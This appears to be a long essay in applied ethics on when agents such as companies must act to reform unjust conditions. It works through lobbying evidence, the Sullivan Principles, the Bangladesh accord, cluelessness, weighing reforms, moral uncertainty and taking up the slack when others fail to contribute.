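In an invented example, a law would be worth $10 billion to society after compliance costs, and has a 20% chance of passing. A company is considering a $50 million campaign to support it. If the campaign goes to plan, the chance rises to 23%. The extra three percentage points add $300 million in expected value, so the net expected gain is $250 million. But opponents might use the company's involvement to discredit the law. If this lowers the chance to 19%, the campaign loses $100 million in expected value on top of its cost, for a net expected loss of $150 million.

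If *q* is the probability of a backlash, the expected value of the campaign in millions of dollars is:

> 250(1 − *q*) − 150*q* = 250 − 400*q*

This equals zero when *q* is 250/400, or 62.5%. By this measure, the campaign is worth running as long as the chance of a backlash is lower than that.

The apparently comfortable margin is sensitive to the other guesses. If a backlash would lower the law's chance to 15% instead of 19%, the loss would be $550 million and the break-even probability would fall to about 31%. With no risk of backlash, the campaign would pay for itself by raising the law's chance from 20% to 20.5%, a difference nobody can reliably detect.

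The company wouldn't learn much from the result either, since the law fails 77% of the time even when the campaign goes to plan. Distinguishing a pass rate of 23% from one of 20% takes about 3,000 bills with such a campaign and 3,000 similar bills without one, by the usual statistical standards (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

A positive result in this calculation shows only that the campaign is better than doing nothing. The company might do more good by spending the $50 million on another law. The calculation also doesn't address whether the company's influence would be legitimate.

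### Does money win?

Political scientists have tried to measure private influence on American law directly. A team led by Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech picked 98 national policy issues at random, which avoided the usual bias towards famous fights. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, collected data on over 1,200 organisations and followed the issues for four years. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry et al. 2009) reports that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

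*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the project, compared each organisation's resources with whether it got what it wanted, and found no correlation as high as 0.10. It then added up the resources on each side of an issue. The side with more won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource.

One of their cases is a 3% tax on telephone bills, which Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups campaigned to abolish it around 2000. They had plenty of money, a former White House counsel as a lobbyist and no organised opposition, and the House voted for abolition with only two members against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and the session ended. By the next session the budget surplus was gone, and there was no longer any chance of abolishing the tax.

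These results are consistent with lobbying having an effect. Leech and colleagues explain that when one side mobilises, its opponents often do too, and that rich and poor groups often join the same coalition. If spending by one side provokes spending by the other, the two will roughly cancel out, and money will look unrelated to success even if either side would lose badly if it stopped spending.

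The study's sample is also too small to detect small effects. The researchers could compare two sides' resources on at most 65 of the 98 issues, so the margin of error on the richer side's win rate is about 12 percentage points. The results rule out the 80% win rate that Leech and colleagues would expect if money bought influence, but not the three-point gain in the campaign example.

Such a small effect can still be valuable. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) modelled lobbying on all the federal energy bills of one two-year Congress. Kang estimated that lobbying spending had a very small effect on a bill's chance of passing but earned an average return of over 130%, which is possible because the bills were worth so much to the firms. Those returns went to the companies, however, and a company lobbying for a public benefit may face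 different opponents.

An agent can learn something from these studies about where it is likely to be very effective. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, who include members of the same team, write that business interests can get their way when nobody opposes them or when their opponents "can't fight every battle". A company may therefore have more influence over an obscure technical rule than over a law that gets wide news coverage.

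### The dispute over Gilens and Page

Other researchers have studied whose opinions become law. Martin Gilens collected surveys on 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002, estimated support for each among Americans at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded from the data that economic elites and business groups had substantial influence on policy, while average citizens had little or none.

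Gilens and Page did not claim that average citizens always lose. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a reply to the political scientist Peter Enns, Gilens (2015) argues that ordinary people often get the policies they want because richer people want them too. On this account, ordinary people get those policies without influencing the decision. Bashir (2015) points out in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that the main claim of Gilens and Page is therefore about causes, and that the preferences of ordinary and richer people are highly correlated.

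Gilens tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this step produced Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Invented figures for the share of bills that pass show how this can happen:

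| | 30% of poor people in favour | 50% in favour | 70% in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills that rich people like more | 40% pass | 50% pass | (none) |
| Bills that poor people like more | (none) | 30% pass | 40% pass |
| All bills, with equal numbers of each kind | 40% pass | 40% pass | 40% pass |

Within each kind of bill, 20 points more support among the poor raises the pass rate by 10 points, but in the combined data their support seems to make no difference. Enns finds a similar pattern in Gilens's data, where policies that affluent people liked more than other people did were also more likely to pass.

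Enns's simulations show that preferences are so similar across income groups that policymakers would appear to respond to both groups even if they followed only one. He therefore does not conclude that the government listens to everyone equally. He also notes that a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, so the data cannot be used to draw conclusions about billionaires.

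The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low-* (2026), Gelman points out that policies still pass more often when the affluent like them more than others do, which sounds like an advantage. Enns replies that this could hardly benefit the affluent when they oppose the policy themselves. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent supported a cut to Medicare, compared with 6% of the poorest group. Enns seems right that the data can't support the claim that average citizens have no influence. Gelman's broader belief that the very rich have more influence could still be true, but it needs other evidence.

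This well-known dispute is less relevant than it might seem to a company deciding whether to campaign, because even a perfect estimate of how closely policy follows an income group's opinions would not show what happens when one firm spends $50 million on one bill.

### The Sullivan Principles

Company histories have the opposite limitation. They describe in detail what particular firms did, but we can't observe what would have happened in the same country if those firms had acted differently.

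Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and tried to get the company to leave apartheid South Africa. By 1975, according to The Harvard Crimson, he had not persuaded any American company to withdraw. General Motors could have left, but Sullivan had only one seat on its board.

In March 1977 he tried something more modest, a voluntary code for American employers in South Africa. Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles* lists its six original criteria: desegregated workplaces, fair employment, equal pay for equal work, training, more black managers, and better living conditions outside work. General Motors and eleven other companies signed at the start. Schmidt, in *One Step—In the Wrong Direction*, a critical account of the code, counts 144 signatories among about 350 American companies by October 1981. Those 144 companies employed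 about 83,000 people of all races, in a country of roughly 30 million.

A company could do almost everything on the original list without challenging apartheid law. Sullivan raised the requirements over time. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*, in 1984 he added a demand that companies recognise black trade unions and a seventh principle requiring them to work to end the laws and customs that impeded social, economic and political justice. Huber (1984), in *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, complained that the voluntary code had become a "bureaucratic quagmire".

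Sullivan then gave the South African government until 31 May 1987 to end apartheid. It did not, and three days later he called on the nearly 200 American companies still there to leave within nine months. The Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* reports that he credited many companies with great strides towards equal opportunity but said "the main pillars of apartheid still remain". Black South Africans still could not vote. He also asked for an American trade embargo, which he thought would work only if other countries joined. A council of 104 chief executives rejected a general withdrawal and promised to keep following the principles without him. The Reagan administration also wanted the companies to stay.

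Sullivan judged the outcome, which doesn't settle how much difference the code made. In 1985 an Exxon spokesperson, quoted by Multinational Monitor, cited the organisation of black unions and the repeal of the ban on mixed marriages as examples of what people had achieved. But black workers in Durban had held mass strikes in 1973, four years before the code existed, and the historian Mattie Webb argues that the reforms to union law served business and foreign investors more than workers. Critics at the time thought the code did harm by giving companies a respectable reason to stay. If they were right, it made companies less likely to withdraw.

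The effect of leaving is just as hard to estimate. More than 100 American companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the 18 months before Sullivan's announcement, but a factory can keep running under a new owner who has signed no fair employment code. Negotiations to end apartheid began in 1990 and the first election open to all races was held in 1994, after decades of resistance inside the country, sanctions, economic trouble and the end of the Cold War. We can't tell from this one case how much each of these contributed. The case gives a company good reason to doubt that ten years of fair employment will bring down an unjust legal system, but it doesn't provide a number to use in estimating the company's effect.

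### The Bangladesh accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working for foreign buyers had visited factories in the building but checked only working conditions, not the structure.

Unions had already proposed a binding safety agreement. The American clothing company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo signed it in 2012, but it needed four companies to take effect, so for a year their signatures changed nothing. After the collapse, unions and labour groups pushed for a new version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. H&M, then the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, agreed to sign in May 2013, and several large competitors quickly followed. More than 200 brands eventually took part.

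The accord worked through the brands' power as customers. Independent engineers inspected the suppliers' factories and published their findings, and the suppliers had to make repairs on a schedule. Brands had to make sure suppliers could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and did so twice. In 2018, one brand settled for $2.3 million.

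The programme covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. In its first five years, the factories fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards that engineers had found in their initial inspections. The evidence of change is strong because fire doors, sprinklers and stronger columns are much easier to count than progress towards ending apartheid.

It is harder to say how much of the change the accord caused. After the collapse, the Bangladeshi government also amended its labour law, the United States suspended trade privileges for the country, and a separate group of mostly North American retailers started its own inspections. Factories outside both private schemes depended on a government programme and made repairs much more slowly. This is some evidence that the accord helped, but those factories also tended to be smaller and poorer, and might have been slower anyway.

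A randomised trial can deal with this problem. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Laura Boudreau, 2024) reports a trial with foreign buyers and 84 Bangladeshi garment factories. At a randomly chosen group of the factories, the buyers enforced a legal requirement to have safety committees made up of workers and managers. Those factories complied better with the law and had more effective committees than the rest, with most of the improvement at better-managed factories. Because the factories that got the extra enforcement were chosen at random, differences in management or wealth between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result.

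The trial is evidence that buyers can influence their own suppliers by acting together. It does not show that they could get a government to build a national inspectorate, which is what the clothing company would be trying to do. The accord's overall success also does not show what one more signature would achieve. If a brand's suppliers all sell to existing signatories, engineers are already inspecting them, so the brand would add money and pressure by joining, but no new factories. H&M's signature mattered more because other companies were waiting to see what it would do.

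### Effects that nobody can foresee

All these estimates cover only a few years, but the effects of an act continue after that. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, a century before the birth of Jesus, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Most acts have long-run effects that are just as hard to predict, because even a small change in people's routines affects when they meet and have children, and therefore who exists centuries later. Lenman concludes that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

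The campaign example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose the law might also produce a long-run gain or loss of $100 billion. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out and the campaign is still worth $250 million. If the loss has a 55% chance and the gain 45%, the expected long-run effect is a loss of $10 billion. This cancels the law's entire value, so the $50 million the company spent on the campaign has no expected benefit.

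Some philosophers, including J. J. C. Smart, have replied that the effects of an act fade like ripples on a pond. Many effects may fade this way, but changes in who exists tend to spread, since the children who exist because of an act have descendants of their own.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves offers a better reply to part of the problem. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might leaving her on the kerb. The agent has no reason to think one more likely to do so than the other, so she can treat them as equally likely to and decide by the foreseeable effects. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

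Greaves is more worried about complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Stricter labour inspection might drive factories to a country with worse conditions, or push firms to invest in machinery and training that raise wages for decades. These possibilities don't cancel out by symmetry, and two reasonable people could put the chance of a good long-run outcome at 45% and 55%. With the figures above, the campaign's expected value would range from minus $50 million to plus $550 million.

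One response is to act on the single most plausible probability. This gives a definite decision, but one that may rest on an arbitrary guess. Another is to accept the whole range. The evidence then favours neither campaigning nor staying out, and a duty that depends on total consequences becomes indeterminate. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that a large enough foreseeable benefit can still be decisive. If the law were worth $50 billion instead of $10 billion, the campaign would have a positive value across the whole range. This is reassuring for the most serious harms, provided that the range isn't much wider than people think. More research would narrow the range for some questions, but hardly at all for effects centuries away.

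Lenman concludes that morality can't depend on total consequences. Someone who thinks that workers have a right not to be locked in at night can object to the practice without forecasting the next five centuries. The capacity principle does require some forecasting, because it applies to agents who can change a condition "effectively". But it requires them to change a particular harmful or unjust condition, not to make all of future history go as well as possible. On that reading, the clothing company has to estimate whether its pressure would get inspectors to the kilns and whether the inspectors would unlock the doors. It must also take account of any serious side effects it can foresee, such as kiln owners moving to a district with no inspectors.

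## Choosing which condition to change

Even if the clothing company could foresee the exact effects of every reform within its power, it would still need some way to rank them. Suppose the labour ministry will grant the company one of two reforms this year. Reform X would provide safety engineers for the 2,000 largest factories, where most of the dangerous machines are. It would prevent many injuries, mostly to workers who earn more than average. Reform Y would tax employers to compensate injured workers everywhere, including at the brick kilns. It would prevent fewer injuries, but the money would go to some of the country's poorest families. On ten-point scales, X scores 8 for safety and 2 for fair distribution, while Y scores 3 and 6.

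If *w* is the weight on safety and 1 − *w* the weight on fair distribution, then:

> Value of X = 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*
>
> Value of Y = 3*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 3*w*

The two scores are equal when 9*w* = 4, so the ranking flips when the weight on safety is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the company weights safety and distribution equally, X gets 5 and Y gets 4.5, and the company concludes that it must press for the engineers. A trade union federation with the same influence might give safety a weight of 0.4. It would then score X at 4.4 and Y at 4.8, and conclude that it must press for the compensation scheme.

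The company and the federation agree on all the facts. If an agent's duty depends on the weights it assigns, they have different duties. If there is one correct weight, one of them is mistaken, but we cannot tell which from the capacity principle. Two AI developers that support rival laws could be in the same position.

A weight also has meaning only relative to its scale. If someone marked safety out of 20 instead of 10, X would score 16 and Y would score 6, and the ranking would flip at a weight of two sevenths. The real disagreement is about whether five of the original safety points are worth more than four points of fair distribution.

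Differences in efficacy change the threshold but don't remove it. If the company could raise the chance of X by 20 percentage points and the chance of Y by 30, the expected gains would be equal at a weight of two thirds. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, points out that people could pursue "expected justice" in this way if a theory could order the alternatives along a line from less just to more. They would also need to know the distances along the line, since otherwise they could not tell how much extra justice would make up for a lower chance of success.

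### Does a reformer need a picture of the just society?

One way to rank injustices is by how far they depart from a perfectly just society. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, holds that the natural duty to remove injustices starts with "the most grievous" by this measure. He ranks his principles of justice in a strict order, with equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. He applies the same order to unjust societies, so the kiln workers' liberty to leave at night should come before anyone's income.

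The order helps less in choosing between X and Y. Rawls counts the integrity of the person among the most basic protections. If that protection covers a worker's hand in a machine, the engineers come first. If an injury is mainly a loss of earnings, the difference principle probably favours compensation. Rawls calls the idea of measuring departures from the ideal "extremely rough" and leaves much of the measuring to intuition.

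One of Rawls's own examples hardly uses the ideal. In it, city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war agree by treaty to enslave them instead. He thinks this form of slavery might be less unjust than the old practice, if it is not hereditary and the slaves are not treated too severely. We can see why just by comparing the two practices from the point of view of someone who might be captured.

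Amartya Sen thinks that all practical reasoning about justice can work like this. In *The Idea of Justice* (Sen 2008), a lecture that preceded his book of the same name, he also defends something close to the capacity principle. He argues that if people can make a change and see that it would reduce injustice, they have a strong reason to make it. He attributes the idea to the Buddha, who compared it to a mother's responsibility for a child who cannot do things for itself.

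Sen argues that people can act on that responsibility without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. We can judge that the United States would be more just if its 40 million uninsured people had medical insurance, even if its other problems remained. Sen also denies that we can rank societies by their distance from the ideal. One society may restrict liberty while another distributes income unfairly, and knowing that both fall short does not settle how to weigh the two failings.

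Boot (2011), in *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, replies that comparisons need a standard too. Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn, but the Matterhorn may be harder to climb. Similarly, if two societies each do better on a different principle of justice, we cannot call either more just overall without weighing the principles. Boot argues that a theory which supplies the weights also determines what perfect justice would be, so Sen cannot separate comparing societies from defining perfect justice. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) adds a harder case, in which a society can become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for later ones.

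Boot is right that choosing between X and Y requires weights. But an agent can have a view about how much safety to trade for fairness without picturing a perfect society, and Rawls's picture of one doesn't supply the weights. The long-run problem is a better reason to have some ideal in mind. Suppose the company could quickly secure a private inspection scheme for exporters. Once their own factories were safe, the exporters might stop pressing for a public inspectorate that would also visit the kilns. To notice this risk, the company needs a goal beyond the next reform, though that goal need only be a working public inspectorate.

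Sen expects some comparisons to remain unresolved "even with full information", but his method can still shorten the list. A reform W that scored 2 for both safety and distribution would be worse than X on safety and no better on distribution, and it would be worse than Y on both. The company can discard W without agreeing on a weight, as long as safety counts for something, but X and Y both stay on the list.

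### Basic rights and expected welfare

Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) gives priority to the rights that people need in order to enjoy any others, above all physical security and subsistence. A kiln worker whose foreman can beat him for complaining can hardly exercise a right to free speech. This priority is a good reason to open the kilns before improving the country's trademark law, for example. It doesn't settle the choice between X and Y, because the engineers would protect workers' physical security and the compensation would feed injured workers' families.

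The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf makes a similar complaint about using human rights to judge climate policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and others think rights are too inflexible and give no guidance when trade-offs are necessary. Moellendorf would judge policies by their effect on poverty instead. Critics answer that poverty is too narrow a measure because it leaves out harms such as forcing people off their land.

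Absolute priority for basic rights would also rank a reform that prevented one injury a year above one that doubled the income of everyone living just above subsistence. Most people would reject that ranking, but once they allow a large enough gain in income to outweigh a small gain in security, they again need an exchange rate between the two.

One way to choose is to rank reforms by expected welfare, meaning how much each would improve people's lives, adjusted for its chance of success. In principle this ranks every option, but only once someone has decided how to compare a lost finger with a month's wages. Some losses may not fit on a common scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, people whose identity is tied to a particular place may lose something that no payment can replace.

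The agent must also decide how much weight to give future welfare. Suppose a training college for safety engineers would prevent 100 injuries thirty years from now, while a team of foreign inspectors would prevent 50 this year. The college is the better choice at a discount rate of 1% a year, when the 100 later injuries count as much as 74 this year, but the inspectors are better at 5%, when the later injuries count as much as 23.

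Economists often discount future income because people will probably be richer by then and need it less. That is a weaker reason to discount future injuries, such as a crushed hand. Many philosophers reject the other common reason, which is simply that the harm comes later. How much we discount future harm matters a great deal for slow problems such as climate change. The economist William Nordhaus has calculated an "optimal" policy that would let temperatures rise by 3.5°C by 2100, compared with the 2°C that was the usual target for many years.

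### When removing one defect makes things worse

Even an agreed ranking of injustices by severity can be a bad guide to reform if the injustices interact. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a theorem about this, known as the general theory of the second best. Economists already knew that perfectly competitive markets are efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if perfect competition is out of reach, getting as close to it as possible is not necessarily the best policy for governments.

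Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the mathematics behind the theorem. Each option is a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, which describe its features. A function F scores the options, and a constraint G limits which combinations are possible:

> Maximise F(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0

The best option meets a set of conditions that balance a little more of one feature against a little less of another. If a new obstacle makes one of these conditions impossible to meet, meeting the others may no longer lead to the best remaining option, so the agent has to solve the whole problem again.

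Suppose one firm owns all of a country's dye works, charges high prices and sells 100,000 tonnes of dyed cloth a year. No law stops it from emptying its waste into the river, and the waste from each tonne of cloth causes $40 of damage downstream. If the government breaks up the monopoly, prices fall and sales rise to 160,000 tonnes. Buyers value the extra 60,000 tonnes at an average of $20 a tonne more than they cost to make, a gain of $1.2 million. But the extra pollution does $2.4 million of damage, so the country is $1.2 million a year worse off. If the government had first made the dye works clean their waste, breaking up the monopoly would probably have helped.

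*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* adds that introducing another defect can even be an improvement. The paper strongly criticizes the theory, comparing it to filling imaginary boxes. The criticism has some merit, because the theorem does not identify which reforms will backfire. Finding that out still requires investigating the facts of each case, such as what a dye works puts in the river.

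Political philosophers have debated whether the problem affects values as well as institutions. Wiens quotes an example from Robert Goodin, in which your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If you can't have one, you may prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford matches your ideal in two of three respects. An obvious reply is that colour and age are not what makes a car good. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that if we describe societies by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each is always better, the best achievable society may well be the one closest to the ideal.

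Wiens argues that the theorem applies to values too. If a society cannot reach the ideal balance between freedom and equality, it should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between freedom and security. For example, if a dictatorship keeps freedom at a quarter of its ideal level, reformers have no reason to hold security down to a quarter just to preserve the proportion. This is compatible with Schwarz's suggestion, which concerns how much of each value a society has. Choosing whichever option is closest to the ideal doesn't settle the choice between X and Y, since one is closer on safety and the other on distribution.

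### Effects on other problems

Reforms in different areas also interact, so Caney rejects theories of justice that deal with climate change alone. He calls these theories "isolationist" and defends an "integrationist" approach, which treats climate together with poverty, health, trade and migration.

His examples are policies that reduce emissions at someone else's expense. A carbon tax that counts the emissions from transporting goods could price African farmers out of foreign markets. Biofuels replace oil, but people have linked ethanol from American maize to higher food prices, ethanol from Brazilian sugar cane to abuses of workers, and biodiesel from Malaysian palm oil to land grabs. Some countries pay households for the solar power they generate. Those who can afford the panels benefit, while poorer customers help pay for them through their bills.

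With a theory of climate justice alone, an agent could rank these policies by the carbon they save, but couldn't decide how many tonnes of carbon are worth a farmer's livelihood. Settling for a weaker climate target doesn't avoid the problem, because more warming also destroys crops and homes. Caney compares the isolationist to the clumsy butcher in Plato's *Phaedrus*, who doesn't cut at the joints.

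The Stanford Encyclopedia article reports a practical reply from isolationists. People disagree deeply about general theories of justice, so negotiators who insist on settling one first may never reach a climate agreement. This is a good reason to keep a negotiation's agenda short, but it doesn't help an agent decide what to ask for. The clothing company could talk to the ministry only about inspections and still consider what would happen to brick prices, and to the families who need houses, if the inspectors closed half the kilns.

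Caney's own general theory is egalitarian and measures people's shares by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as living in good health. He invites readers who prefer a different theory to use it instead, which may give them a different ranking.

### When theories agree, and when they don't

Boot accepts that all reasonable theories of justice condemn flagrant injustices, and locking workers in at night is surely one of them. But people who agree that the practice is unjust may still disagree about whether to address it or the burns at the dye works first, and about whether to send inspectors or prosecute the foremen.

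If every theory that an agent takes seriously ranks one act above another, the agent should presumably prefer that act. *Accounting for Context* (2026) calls this the weak Pareto principle and identifies a class of decision methods that violate it. These methods let the context change how much confidence the agent places in each theory. Suppose a generous theory scores reforms A and B at 8 and 9, and a strict theory scores them at 2 and 3. Both rank B higher. But if the context leads the agent to judge A by the generous theory and B by the strict one, A scores 8 and B scores 3, so the agent chooses A. Keeping the same confidence in each theory for every option avoids this mistake.

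Conflicts between theories are harder to resolve. The simplest rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, explain that the result can depend on how one counts theories. Someone with 60% confidence in consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and 30% in Kantianism would follow consequentialism. But if the 60% is split equally between three versions of consequentialism, each has only 20%, and the same person would follow Kantianism.

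The rule also leaves out how much is at stake. Suppose the company is 60% confident that the right weight on safety is 0.4 and 40% confident that it is 0.8. Y scores slightly higher than X on its favourite view, 4.8 to 4.4, but X scores far higher on the other, 6.8 to 3.6. Barrett and Schmidt prefer a method that multiplies each view's score for an option by the agent's confidence in that view and adds up the results. By this method X gets 5.36 and Y gets 4.32, so the company should back X even though it thinks Y is probably better.

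The calculation is easy here because both views use the same scale. Critics of the method doubt that we can compare the stakes of theories as different as utilitarianism and a theory of absolute rights. Barrett and Schmidt think defenders have answered this objection, but they also mention methods that avoid the comparison by treating theories as if they were voting or bargaining.

Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, rejects the whole approach. She argues that an agent should do what is in fact morally required, whatever its doubts. Otherwise, people who hold a false moral view would have an excuse for acting on it. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies that a theory of moral uncertainty can avoid this implication. Harman is useful in warning against treating sincerity as a defence, but her argument does not help the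 company choose, since neither the company nor anyone judging it by her standard knows which weight is correct.

Disagreement with other people is a further problem. Barrett and Schmidt ask whether governments should enforce laws that some reasonable people reject. They conclude that governments have a weighty reason not to, but that very high stakes can override it. One reason they give is that the objectors may be right. Another is that many plausible theories include a presumption against coercion, while no plausible theory includes one in favour of it.

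They illustrate the value of compromise with three possible laws. One person thinks Law 2 would be great and Law 3 disastrous, and another thinks the reverse. Both think having no law would be disastrous and Law 1 would be acceptable. Someone who found the two moral views equally credible would probably choose Law 1, even though it is neither person's first choice.

If a company successfully lobbies for a law, the government will enforce that law on everyone. The company is therefore freer to follow its own view when it spends its own money on gloves than when it lobbies for X. Whether it has the right to impose its ranking on others is a separate, later question. The company also has a reason to look for a reform like Law 1. Suppose a smaller inspectorate, Reform Z, would pay the fines it collects to injured workers and score 6 for safety and 5 for distribution. Z beats both X and Y at any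 weight on safety between 0.25 and 0.6, so the company and the trade union federation would both choose it without settling their disagreement.

Sometimes no such compromise exists. If X and Y are both better than the present situation on every reasonable view, the company may then choose either, as the cannery could choose between street lights and a minibus, but it may not use its influence for W.

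## Setting the agent's share when others do not act

A company that has settled on a reform rarely has to pay for it alone. Suppose ten equally wealthy clothing companies buy cloth in a country, all have the same ties to its dye mills, and together they owe the country a public inspectorate. The inspectorate costs 100 units, and one unit pays for one inspector for ten years. If the companies divide the cost equally, each owes 10 units. Now suppose four of them refuse to pay.

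What the other six firms owe depends on how large a burden a duty can place on anyone, and on whether one firm's refusal can add to another's duty.

### How much cost an agent must bear

Singer's *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, written in 1971 about refugees from East Bengal, gives the most demanding answer. His strong principle requires people to prevent bad things whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A comfortable person would have to keep giving until another pound would hurt her as much as it would help a refugee, at which point she would be almost as poor as the refugee. Under his weak principle, she may stop once giving more would mean sacrificing anything morally significant.

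Singer thinks the strong principle is correct and the weak one too easy to evade. He later agreed with the philosopher John Arthur that someone could consider being fashionably dressed morally significant without being obviously irrational. A company's directors could say the same about their dividend, and the weak principle would then require nothing of them. The strong principle rules out this excuse but could require a rich company to give away nearly everything it has. Its main limit is practical. Singer notes that a country that gave away 40% of its national income might shrink its economy so much that it gave less than if it had stopped at 25%. A company that gives away its working capital similarly reduces what it can give later.

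Wood's "modest cost" condition demands less than the strong principle and is harder to evade than the weak one, since a company can bear a cut in its dividend. But Wood gives no figure, so one director might think 12 units modest while another would accept 15.

Liam Murphy sets the limit differently in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). Under his compliance condition, an agent who does its part should never have to bear more than it would if everyone else did theirs. If a firm would owe 10 units when everyone contributes, it still owes only 10 when others do not, even if it could pay 50 without noticing the loss.

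Singer had considered a similar argument, that he need not give more than £5 to the Bengal Relief Fund because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his circumstances gave that much. He replied that this follows only if everyone else does give £5. When he wrote, donors of all kinds had given about £65 million of the £464 million needed to keep the refugees alive for a year, so anyone who stopped at £5 could see that the money would run out.

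### The ten firms

As more firms refuse, the burden on the rest grows quickly:

| Firms that pay | Total if each pays 10 | Payment per firm to reach 80 | Payment per firm to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 50 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 25 |

Suppose first that every unit does some good whatever the total. If the six firms pay only their fair shares, they raise 60 units and the country gets 60 inspectors. Murphy would require no more. To cover the whole gap, each firm would have to pay 16.7 units, two thirds more than its fair share. Singer's strong principle would require this as long as the last unit did the workers more good than it did the firm harm. If a modest cost means at most 15 units, Wood's condition would allow a duty to pay up to 15 units per firm, which would raise 90 in total.

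All these limits, except a very lax reading of Singer's weak principle, allow a duty to contribute at least 10 units, and the dispute is over the next 6.7.

### Taking up the slack

Philosophers use the phrase "taking up the slack" to mean covering for people who don't do their part. In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, Miller (2008) asks whether countries must take up the slack when others break a fair climate agreement. He considers three options for a country: doing what the agreement requires, doing more to make up the shortfall, or doing only as much as the others do on average.

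Miller rejects matching the average because it could start a race to the bottom. The ten firms pay an average of 6 units. If the six that pay each cut their payment to 6, the average falls to 3.6, and if they keep matching it, each pays less than 1 unit after five rounds of cuts. A country that does less than its share also helps cause the harm that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

He also rejects a general duty to do more than one's share, because it would be unfair to the countries that comply and would encourage the others to do even less. He allows a possible exception if the world is about to pass a tipping point and only further cuts can prevent disaster. But he adds that people deeply disagree about whether the world is in that position, so a country could probably find a forecast to support either using the exception or avoiding it.

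Valentini reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the victims can demand. The dye workers can complain to the four firms that refused, but the other six have already paid what they owed. On her account, unless a contract or a role requires the six to cover for others, any duty they have to pay more is one of beneficence rather than justice, and the workers can't demand it, however weighty it is.

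This distinction makes little difference to a firm deciding what to pay, but it matters more to anyone thinking of forcing the firm to pay. Valentini accepts that forcing people to take up the slack can be justified when lives are at stake, but thinks it still infringes their rights. Whoever forces them should apologise, and the people who refused to do their part should ideally pay compensation.

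Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, defends an enforceable duty to take up the slack when others don't do their share. She imagines ten adults beside a lake in which ten children are drowning. One adult easily saves all ten. If each adult had a duty to save one child regardless of what the others did, the remaining nine would still each have a duty to save a child, which is bizarre. Stemplowska concludes that people's duties depend on what remains to be done.

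The lake case shows that other people's actions can reduce a duty, but someone could accept this and still treat the fair share as a maximum. She has another argument that addresses this view more directly. Nobody decent thinks that we must help children orphaned by a flood but not children orphaned by murder. Other people's wrongdoing can therefore add to the duties of innocent people, and it would be odd to make an exception when the wrong is failing to help.

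Stemplowska puts effectiveness before fairness only when people are in dire need, and she does not require anyone to bear an unreasonable burden. She doubts, for example, that a lecturer must mark the exam scripts a colleague has neglected. Severe chemical burns would presumably count as dire need, but a shortage of training courses for dyers would not.

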